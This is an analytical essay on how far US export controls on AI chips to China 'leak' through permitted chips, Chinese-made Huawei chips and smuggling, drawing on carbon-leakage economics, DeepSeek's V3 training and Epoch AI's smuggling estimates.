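The term "leakage" comes from climate economics. Felder and Rutherford (1993), in *Unilateral CO2 Reductions and Carbon Leakage*, simulated what would happen if only the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cut its emissions. In the simulation, global emissions fell by less than the OECD's cut because production of basic materials grew elsewhere, and because lower OECD oil imports reduced the world oil price, so other countries used more energy. The UN climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020), in *Carbon leakage in a small open economy*, estimate a rate of about 70% for a Danish carbon tax, so a Danish cut of 100 tonnes would lower global emissions by only 30 tonnes.

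Leakage can be negative or exceed 100%. One model that the IPCC cites gives rates of up to 130%, at which a climate policy raises global emissions. Leakage from a chip ban would exceed 100% if the ban led Chinese chipmakers to expand so much that buyers ended up with more compute than they would have had without the ban. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reports modeled rates from −8% to 90% across 25 studies, with an average of 27%. Negative leakage can occur when clean technologies spread to countries without the policy. For chips, it could occur if foreign data centers turned away Chinese customers they were allowed to serve.

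Chen and colleagues also found that leakage is lower when a policy covers more of the world's emissions. A 10-percentage-point increase in coverage is associated with a leakage rate about 4.7 points lower. A chip control that covers more products and countries should leak less for a similar reason, though the carbon figures can't be used to estimate how much less.

Leakage is easier to measure for carbon than for compute, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Compute is not uniform, so its leakage rate depends on the unit. Suppose the developer with 100 restricted chips and a load of 50 wants 50 more restricted chips so that it can train on 100. A ban denies it those chips, so it buys 30 H20s that it would not otherwise have bought. With β at 1.2, the H20s free 36 restricted chips, and the developer trains on 86. It has regained 36 of the 50 chips it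 lost for training, a leakage rate of 72%. In H100-equivalents, the 30 H20s count as only 4.5, and the rate appears to be 9%. With β between 0.42 and 0.68, the rate in training compute would be 25% to 41%.

H20s count as leakage only if the developer bought them because of a restriction. A developer might want some anyway, since H20s are attractive for some inference. Zhong and colleagues put the cost of an H20 machine at about 35% of that of an H800 machine. If the developer would have bought 20 of its 30 H20s without the restriction, only the other 10 count as leakage. Those 10 free 12 restricted chips, so the leakage rate falls from 72% to 24%.

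### Differences between aid and chip controls

Aid adds to a government's budget, whereas an export control removes an option and leaves the buyer to pay for a substitute. A grant is therefore a better analogy for permitting the H20 than for banning the H100. A government also collects new tax revenue every year, but a developer's stock of restricted chips is not replenished automatically. Once permitted chips have freed the whole stock, buying more of them frees nothing unless smuggling or renting adds to the stock. The existing restricted chips also gradually fail or become obsolete.

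A government also has one treasury, while chips in China belong to many companies. For instance, company A might have 100 restricted chips and a load of 20, while company B has no restricted chips and a load of 30. Together they have the same 100 chips and load of 50 as the developer in the example, so a model that treats them as one buyer predicts that 30 permitted chips will raise training compute from 50 to 86. But A already trains on 80 of its chips. If B buys all 30 permitted chips, it needs 25 for its users and trains on the other 5, which adds 0.75 to training compute. If A buys them instead, its training compute rises from 80 to 102. Companies can narrow the gap between the prediction and the outcome by selling each other computing services, but estimates based on national totals will still tend to overstate displacement.

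Even within one company, freed chips may be too scattered to use together. Zhong and colleagues write that companies typically run several medium-sized data centers with different kinds of chips, and that ordinary training is hard to spread across them because the chips exchange so much data. A company that frees 200 H800s at each of 50 sites has 10,000 more chips available, but they don't form a single cluster. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, which may further limit their use.

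This problem affects reinforcement learning less, because the machines that generate attempts can work independently as long as they regularly receive the latest weights. Gao and colleagues sent 61 gigabytes of weights from one cluster to another in 9 to 30 seconds, depending on the type of connection. As reinforcement learning takes up more of frontier training, scattered chips become more useful.

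Unlike moving money between budget lines, moving work between chips takes engineering. Gao and colleagues wrote about 60,000 lines of code for their system, which then ran for a week on more than 3,000 chips to train a model for an Alibaba coding product. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes how best to divide the generation of attempts among different kinds of chips as a still unsolved problem. Software can also make the permitted chip more useful. LMSYS reports that improvements raised the output of each H20 from 320 to 703 tokens per second in one setting. Some of these improvements would help an H100 too, and only those that help the H20 more raise β. Because this engineering takes time, leakage through displacement is likely to be lower in the first months after a rule change than a few years later.

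Buyers can hide what their chips do, which is the difference from aid that matters most for measurement. Shortly before the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, the Washington think tank IFP argued that the United States had no effective oversight of where AI chips go after export. US rules already barred the use of H20s in supercomputers above a certain size. IFP calculated that Chinese companies would have to spread a pending order of 1.3 million H20s over about 500 data centers to comply, and judged that Tencent had probably broken the rule already by training a large model on H20s.

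But compliance would not have prevented displacement. If the buyers had put the H20s in 500 small data centers and used them only to answer users' questions, an inspector would have found every H20 doing permitted work. Meanwhile, the H800s that used to answer those questions could have been used for training. To detect this, the inspector would have to know how the H800s would have been used without the H20s.

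Economists studying aid could at least start from government budgets, but AI companies do not publish comparable accounts of how they divide their chips between training and inference. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, none would say. Without such data, researchers cannot estimate displacement with regressions like those in the aid studies. They have to work from the number of chips sold, the performance of each chip model, and assumptions about who uses the chips and for what.

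## How far permitted and Chinese-made chips replace restricted ones

Any estimate of displacement depends on what each chip can do and how many of them Chinese companies hold. The table compares five Nvidia chips with two from Huawei, using the manufacturers' own numbers. "Arithmetic" means dense 8-bit operations, and "links" means the total two-way speed at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbors. The two versions of the Ascend 950 that Huawei announced in September 2025 differ in their memory.

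| Chip | Arithmetic (trillions per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (GB/s) | Status for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | Permitted until October 2023, then restricted |
| H800 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | Permitted until October 2023, then restricted |
| H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | Permitted until April 2025; licenses on offer since July 2025 |
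| H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | Restricted until January 2026, then permitted under license |
| B200 | about 4,500 | 180 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Always restricted |
| Ascend 910C | 1,504 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | Chinese-made; US rules limit its components |
| Ascend 950 | about 1,000 | 128 or 144 | 1.6 or 4.0 | 2,000 | Chinese-made; US rules limit its components |

Nvidia's A100, its main data-center chip in October 2022, barely met both thresholds of that month's rule, with a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a performance score of 4,992. Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the link speed to 400 and leaving the arithmetic performance and memory unchanged. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way, cutting the link speed from 900 to 400.

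After October 2023, slower links no longer helped a chip avoid the export controls, so Nvidia gave the H20 the same links as the H100, more and faster memory, and 85% less arithmetic throughput. Its TPP of 2,368 is less than half the 4,800 limit. Nvidia probably went that low because exporters had to notify the Bureau about many chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and the H20 is just over 1% below that threshold.

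The government set the limits of January 2026, a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, to fit chips that were already on sale in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives two examples: Nvidia's H200, which was not designed for China and has a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The B200 exceeds both limits. An H200 trains at least as well as an H100, so its buyer can use it for training directly, whereas an H20 adds to training mainly by freeing up other chips.

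### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The best-documented case of training on an export version of a restricted chip is V3, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the H800s that Chinese companies bought. IFP notes that the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months when the US government blocked it.

V3 was a demanding test of slow links. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Much of the model consists of small subnetworks called experts, and each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips repeatedly. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek's clusters use Nvidia's own links between the H800s within a machine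 and a slower network between machines.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways DeepSeek's engineers dealt with this. They wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate on one batch of data while another is in transit, so most communication doesn't delay the calculation. They limited each token to experts on at most four machines. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data.

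Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 180,000 per trillion tokens. Extending the amount of text V3 can handle at once took another 119,000, and the final stage took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours equals 57 days on the full cluster. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. This excludes earlier research and experiments, which are also part of frontier training.

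The H800's slower links evidently did not stop DeepSeek from training a leading model, but how much they slowed training is unknown because no one has published the same run on H100s. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each H800 therefore delivered about 340 trillion operations per second during pretraining, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. Much of that shortfall is unrelated to the links, since part of the work ran at 16 bits and every large run wastes some time. DeepSeek also set aside 20 processing units on each chip, or 15% of the total, for moving data, but an H100 cluster would have needed some of them for that too.

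V3 supports the Bureau's 2023 judgment that chips like the H800 were nearly as good for training as the ones it had already banned. It is weaker evidence that the controls don't matter. DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were permitted, and IFP quotes its chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." DeepSeek also used H800s to serve V3 to its users, so permitted chips could take over that task and free the restricted H800s for other work.

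### Why inference chips now serve training

Developers now have a use for inference chips during training as well as after it, because training requires large amounts of model output. In 2022 it was reasonable to think they needed these chips only after training. Some of this output is the attempts that reinforcement learning requires, and some is synthetic data, text that one model writes for another model, or for its own successor, to learn from.

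Suppose a developer wants a million worked solutions to hard problems, each about 10,000 tokens long, and only one attempt in ten is good enough to keep. The model has to generate 10 million attempts, or 100 billion tokens. At 703 tokens per second per chip, the rate that LMSYS reported for the H20 in one setting, 1,000 H20s would finish in about 40 hours. The chips could be spread across several data centers, since the developer only has to collect the finished text.

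This job would take about 40,000 chip-hours, little more than 1% of what V3 took, so a single batch of synthetic data does not require a huge number of inference chips. Developers need more chips when they repeat the process with every new version of a model, give the model longer problems, or run reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. IFP adds that inference improves a finished model's performance, because reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 give better answers when they can write out more steps first.

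### The dispute over the H20

In April 2025, IFP argued for a ban on the H20. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then had 1.3 million H20s on order, worth $16 billion, which would have more than doubled China's stock of about a million by IFP's estimate. IFP argued that the H20 was 20% faster at inference than the banned H100, and that no Chinese company could supply a chip as good. Huawei's 910C reportedly reached about 60% of the H100's inference performance. The export rule, based on arithmetic performance, had therefore left the better inference chip on sale just as inference became central to frontier development. IFP also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so the factory capacity used for these H20s could have made more advanced chips for buyers in the United States and allied countries. It proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export criteria.

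The 20% matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, so it applies only to work limited by memory bandwidth. At 20%, the pending order would have been worth about 1.6 million H100s for inference. In Gao and colleagues' mathematics test, an H20 did 42% to 68% as much work as an H800, which would make the order worth 550,000 to 880,000. In H100-equivalents, the order is only 195,000. Even 550,000 is far more than the 217,000 H100e of older Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, so IFP's conclusion doesn't depend on the 20%.

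Nvidia's main argument against a ban is that Chinese chipmakers would take the sales it lost. If ByteDance couldn't buy H20s, for example, it would buy from Huawei. Huawei could invest the revenue in its next chip, while ByteDance's engineers fixed the problems in Huawei's software, which would make switching easier for the next customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they gave Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to develop faster. He has since said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-center chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

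The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. An H20 delivered in 2025 could start generating training data that year, while the revenue Huawei gained from a ban would take years to turn into better chips. Both may be right, in which case a ban would reduce Chinese compute at first and raise it later.

The restrictions on the H20 did not cleanly test either side's claims. The US government restricted the chip, then promised licenses for it within three months. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reports that by October, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another downgraded Nvidia chip. Both governments therefore allowed the trade for only a few months, and some buyers probably turned to smugglers during the US ban.

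### What Chinese companies bought legally

ChinaTalk estimates legal purchases by model, mostly from data that the research group Epoch AI compiled.

| Chip | Main period of legal sales | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| H800 | 2023, until October | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
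| AMD MI250X | Until October 2022 | about 3,000 | 582 |
| AMD MI308X | Same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,523 |

The total is about 463,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000, though these figures are much less exact than they look. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so China's share is hard to separate. The later Nvidia chips are easier to count because they were made specifically for China.

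The MI308X figure is probably too high, though correcting it would hardly change the total. The figure is based on 0.66 H100e per chip, but from October 2023 a data-center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or 0.30 H100e, would have needed a license. If the MI308X was permitted, the 32,500 chips were equivalent to less than 10,000 H100e.

The choice of unit matters much more for the H20. The 1.5 million H20s make up about half of the Nvidia total in H100e but about 85% in memory bandwidth, where they match nearly 1.8 million H100s. They therefore supplied most of the inference capacity that Chinese companies bought legally from Nvidia. For training, the H800s provide half as much capacity as the H20s, although the H20s outnumber them 13 to 1.

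### The H200 and two governments' limits

The January 2026 rule allows the sale of H200s and weaker chips under a long list of conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for them. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before shipment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so to meet the testing requirement the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and they incur a 25% US tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the sales on grounds close to Nvidia's, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

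The rule also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this allows up to about a million chips. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. IFP assumes that half were H200s and that three quarters of those stayed in the United States. That gives about 1.6 million H200s, and so a cap of about 800,000 (IFP's own figure is 787,500). IFP reaches a million by allowing for undercounted sales and adding AMD's chips.

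Both assumptions are rough, but the cap is unlikely to rise much because it grows only when Americans buy more H200s, and they have switched to newer chips. Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

A million H200s would equal a million H100e, more than twice what Chinese companies had bought legally until then. IFP calculates that they would give Chinese AI developers about four times the compute that Chinese factories could produce in 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January, so there was enough demand, but the rule's ban on diverting factory capacity from US customers could have limited sales. IFP judges that new production for China would almost certainly divert capacity. The H200 uses the same type of HBM stack as the B200, and IFP estimates that every 100,000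 new H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s if memory makers can't expand.

The Chinese government held back most of the Nvidia H200 chips. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase, and in mid-July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. The first sizable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Chinese regulators wanted the buyers to keep most of them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

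About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter ending October 25, but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

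At the reported price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s, or fewer if the sum includes other equipment. Ninety thousand chips is about a tenth of what the US rule would allow. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong provide more compute, measured in H100e, than all earlier legal purchases combined, so the Chinese government's limit matters a great deal for measuring leakage. A US restriction denies only the compute that buyers would have obtained without it. If the Chinese government would have blocked the H200 anyway, a US ban on it would deny Chinese companies almost nothing, and a leakage rate would have little meaning. But China's import limits may be partly a result of the controls, because Chinese officials might be less worried about relying on American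 chips if the United States had not repeatedly cut off the supply.

Companies in China want more H200s than they are getting. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne cites a July report that companies could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and that Chinese officials wanted them to give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Officials were therefore encouraging the division of labor that the two-chip model predicts.

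Weaker permitted chips are also in short supply. In October 2026, BNN Bloomberg reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, an Nvidia workstation card that costs about $11,400. Nvidia reportedly told its partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of their orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that the companies mainly want the cards for inference and that commercial deliveries should begin in early 2027. A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card because they hoped for something better. The new orders therefore look like substitution caused by the restrictions, but factory capacity limits how far these cards can replace restricted chips.

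### How much China makes itself

ChinaTalk puts the total output of Chinese AI chip companies at about 904,000 H100e (90% range 560,000 to 1.1 million), nearly twice the legal purchases from abroad. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of it, with about 650,000 Ascend 910Cs (499,000 H100e) and 600,000 older 910Bs (202,000 H100e). Alibaba's chip company T-Head is second. It has sold 470,000 chips, but they equal only 70,500 H100e because each has about the arithmetic speed of an H20. Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and five smaller companies supplied the rest.

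These numbers assume that the chips perform as advertised, which ChinaTalk considers an open question. IFP describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, and says that Chinese developers train their models overwhelmingly on American chips. Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking 384 of its 910C chips into one system, the CloudMatrix 384. The system is powerful, but linking chips does not increase the number Huawei can make.

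Much of this output also relied on foreign-made parts. A chip's processor is a small piece of silicon called a die, and Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies, in violation of US rules. A 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two, so the Huawei chips that ChinaTalk counts would need about 1.9 million dies. Huawei could in principle have built all of them with TSMC dies, although Chinese factories probably made some of the dies. In October 2025, IFP wrote that all known teardowns of Huawei's AI chips had found TSMC dies, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

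Past output is a poor guide to what China can produce once the stockpiles run out. Processor dies are difficult to make. IFP cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of the dies for Huawei's AI chips work, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At a 10% yield, a factory has to process seven times as much silicon per working die as it would at 70%.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an even tighter limit. To make it, a manufacturer etches vertical channels through thin memory dies, fills them with copper, and bonds 8 or 12 of the dies into a precisely aligned stack. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate production. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but word of the plan had been out for nearly six months, and Huawei had used the time to stockpile a year's supply. China made almost no HBM in 2025. IFP expected China's 2026 production to be enough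 for about 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, or around 210,000 H100e, which is less than a quarter of the total in ChinaTalk's count.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, predicted that Huawei's output would fall by more than half in 2026 because of manufacturing bottlenecks, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by about two thirds. IFP estimated that under either forecast, Huawei's output would be 1% to 2% of US companies' production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. These estimates use different denominators, but both imply that Huawei can't come close to replacing what Nvidia could supply.

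Huawei's chips can still free other chips for training by taking over inference. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported. If H800s would otherwise have served those users, they are now available for training. The 950 has two versions, each suited to a different stage of inference. The one with slower memory suits processing prompts, which mostly needs arithmetic. The other has about the same memory bandwidth as an H20 and suits generating answers. The number of 950s DeepSeek uses is not public, so the number of chips it has freed is unknown.

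### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's argument about Huawei leads to the more general claim that restricting American chips increases production of Chinese ones. If so, leakage could exceed 100%.

IFP replies that Chinese companies already can't make enough chips to meet demand, so more customers would not increase production. It also argues that the Chinese government guarantees Huawei a market whatever the United States does, for instance by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure, so US sales would do little to slow Huawei's expansion.

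Events in 2026 have mostly supported the second reply. The US government allowed sales of the H200, a far better chip than the H20, but this did not win back the market because Chinese officials held up hundreds of thousands of the chips in Hong Kong. IFP had also predicted that China's import restrictions would be short-lived or shrink if the Chinese government cared about falling further behind, because Chinese factories could not meet demand. A year later the restrictions had loosened only slightly, and IFP seems to have underestimated how much scarcity the Chinese government would accept to help its own industry.

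The first reply is strong for the next year or two. It also affects how to count leakage. China was trying to build its own chip industry long before October 2022, so only the extra production caused by the controls counts. Suppose Huawei's memory supply limits it to 210,000 H100e a year. If it would have sold them all without the ban, leakage through Chinese production is zero, however many Chinese companies use Huawei chips. If the ban raises prices enough for Huawei to produce another 20,000, only those 20,000 count.

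Over a longer period the claim is more plausible, particularly for software, which doesn't depend on memory or working dies. DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run its models on Ascend chips, so other companies can now adopt the chips with less effort. A developer with plenty of Nvidia chips would have had little reason to do that work. There are signs of a response in hardware too. Nine months after the United States restricted foreign HBM, Huawei announced that it had developed its own for the Ascend 950. That looks like a reaction to the memory controls more than to the chip ban. The memory in the first version is less than half as fast as an H20's, but Huawei now has a product it can improve.

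No one has a good estimate of how much of this would have happened without the controls. Making one would require knowing what Chinese companies would have invested if Nvidia's chips had remained freely available, and the effect of the controls is very hard to separate from that of government support for the industry. Growth in Huawei's sales is not enough evidence, because they would also have grown with the general demand for AI.

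How well the chip ban works also depends on the controls on equipment and memory. If Chinese companies could buy foreign HBM and the best chipmaking machines, they would increase production much sooner to meet the extra demand created by a ban on Nvidia's chips. IFP therefore recommends barring sales to China of all immersion lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced dies, and enforcing the HBM controls more strictly.

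## Smuggling routes, estimates and enforcement

A smuggled H100 is itself a restricted chip, so unlike an H20 or a Huawei chip, it fully replaces one. In the model with two kinds of chip, it adds one to the buyer's stock of restricted chips. The number of smuggled chips is hard to estimate, but all of them count as leakage, since a company that could buy an H100 legally would have no reason to pay a smuggler for one.

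### How chips leave legal supply

Most AI chips are shipped in servers, which typically hold eight each. Nvidia sells its chips to server makers, which sell the servers to data center operators and distributors worldwide. A smuggler needs a buyer outside China whom the seller will accept, a route into China, and a customer there.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two main pathways. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud computing company and use it to order large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip companies, then re-export some and keep the rest running. The second pathway is probably harder to detect, because a company with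 working data centers has a good reason to order thousands of chips.

According to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026), prosecutors allege that two men used a fake real estate company in Tampa, Florida, to send 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments. In another case, prosecutors say that three people tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million on behalf of a fake customer in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped that order, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. Estimates of smuggling volume therefore have to separate planned shipments from delivered ones.

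CNAS reports that some smugglers relabeled their shipments as tea or toys. C4ADS (2026), which traces illicit networks through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

The trade is fairly open inside China because Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips. In December 2024, CNAS found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' reported stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Many orders are small. One vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. But a broker reportedly handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, which is more chips than DeepSeek used to train V3.

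C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Purchases like these could matter for weapons research, but they are far too small to affect the training of frontier models.

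### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most complete public list of alleged smuggling cases, two of which account for about 90% of the compute listed.

The larger case involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and two others with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The group allegedly sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on through brokers. Prosecutors also allege that the group moved serial-number labels from real servers to dummies to deceive inspectors, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

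The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to the Southeast Asian company. The indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. It also says that the company could not have stored or used so many servers and that "most" of them went to China, which implies at least $1.25 billion. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100e. If the mix of chips was the same throughout, $510 million corresponds to 29,000 H100e and $1.25 billion to 70,000, so estimates based on the same indictment can differ by a factor of five.

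Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, fits CNAS's second pathway, if the allegations are true. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most seem to be Blackwells. C4ADS adds that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. None of this proves smuggling, since the chips could, for instance, have been in storage or have arrived after Nvidia's count.

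Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that the Bureau of Industry and Security, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia also said that investigators had "debunked" the smuggling claims. In an October 2026 interview, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one" (quoted in *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026).

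Five weeks later, Huang gave the US Senate a different account. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), he said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections in which Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes." He still believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. It is hard to see how Nvidia could have counted every chip if it could not look in every box.

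The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that police in Singapore concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to charge the company's former chief executive, though they assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information. The police are still investigating the company. AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count all its chips. A credible count would do a lot to settle the matter, because it is unlikely to miss 50,000 chips.

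### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026 Epoch AI made two estimates of how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The first is based on chips leaving legal supply ("diversion"), and the second on sales inside China ("resale").

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from a dozen alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI then reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers arrived, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips did. It also assumes that reporting is generally about 80% accurate.

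Finally, Epoch AI divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been detected. It runs the calculation as a simulation, drawing each uncertain number at random many times, but the midpoints approximate the result. Three quarters of the Supermicro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all the smaller cases add up to about 190,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that leaves about 150,000 H100e in known cases, and the estimate of total smuggling then depends on the detection rate.

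| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The full simulation has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone can produce nearly the whole range. Epoch AI puts the detection rate at 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note, with a median of about 25% in both. The difference changes only the low end of the estimate, by about 60,000 H100e in the table.

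The evidence for the 25% detection rate is thin. Epoch AI bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that investigators detect chip smuggling more often than some other illicit trade because catching one repeat offender exposes all the earlier deals. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the smuggling, the rest amounts to roughly six more operations on the scale of Supermicro and Megaspeed, or a very large number of small ones. That is conceivable, since the alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023 and prosecutors did not announce it until March 2026. But if large schemes are easier to find than small ones, applying one rate to both probably overstates the total.

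The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, based on reporters' counts, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI guesses that 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000. Epoch AI repeats the calculation for 2025, with more uncertainty about the number of sellers, and converts the chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). The median estimate for the two years combined is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

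Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion. The result is a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to 700,000, even though the diversion estimate has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. For example, if two methods each give 400,000, 600,000 or 2 million with equal probability, both have a median of 600,000. The median of their average is 1.2 million, because one high draw is enough to pull the average up.

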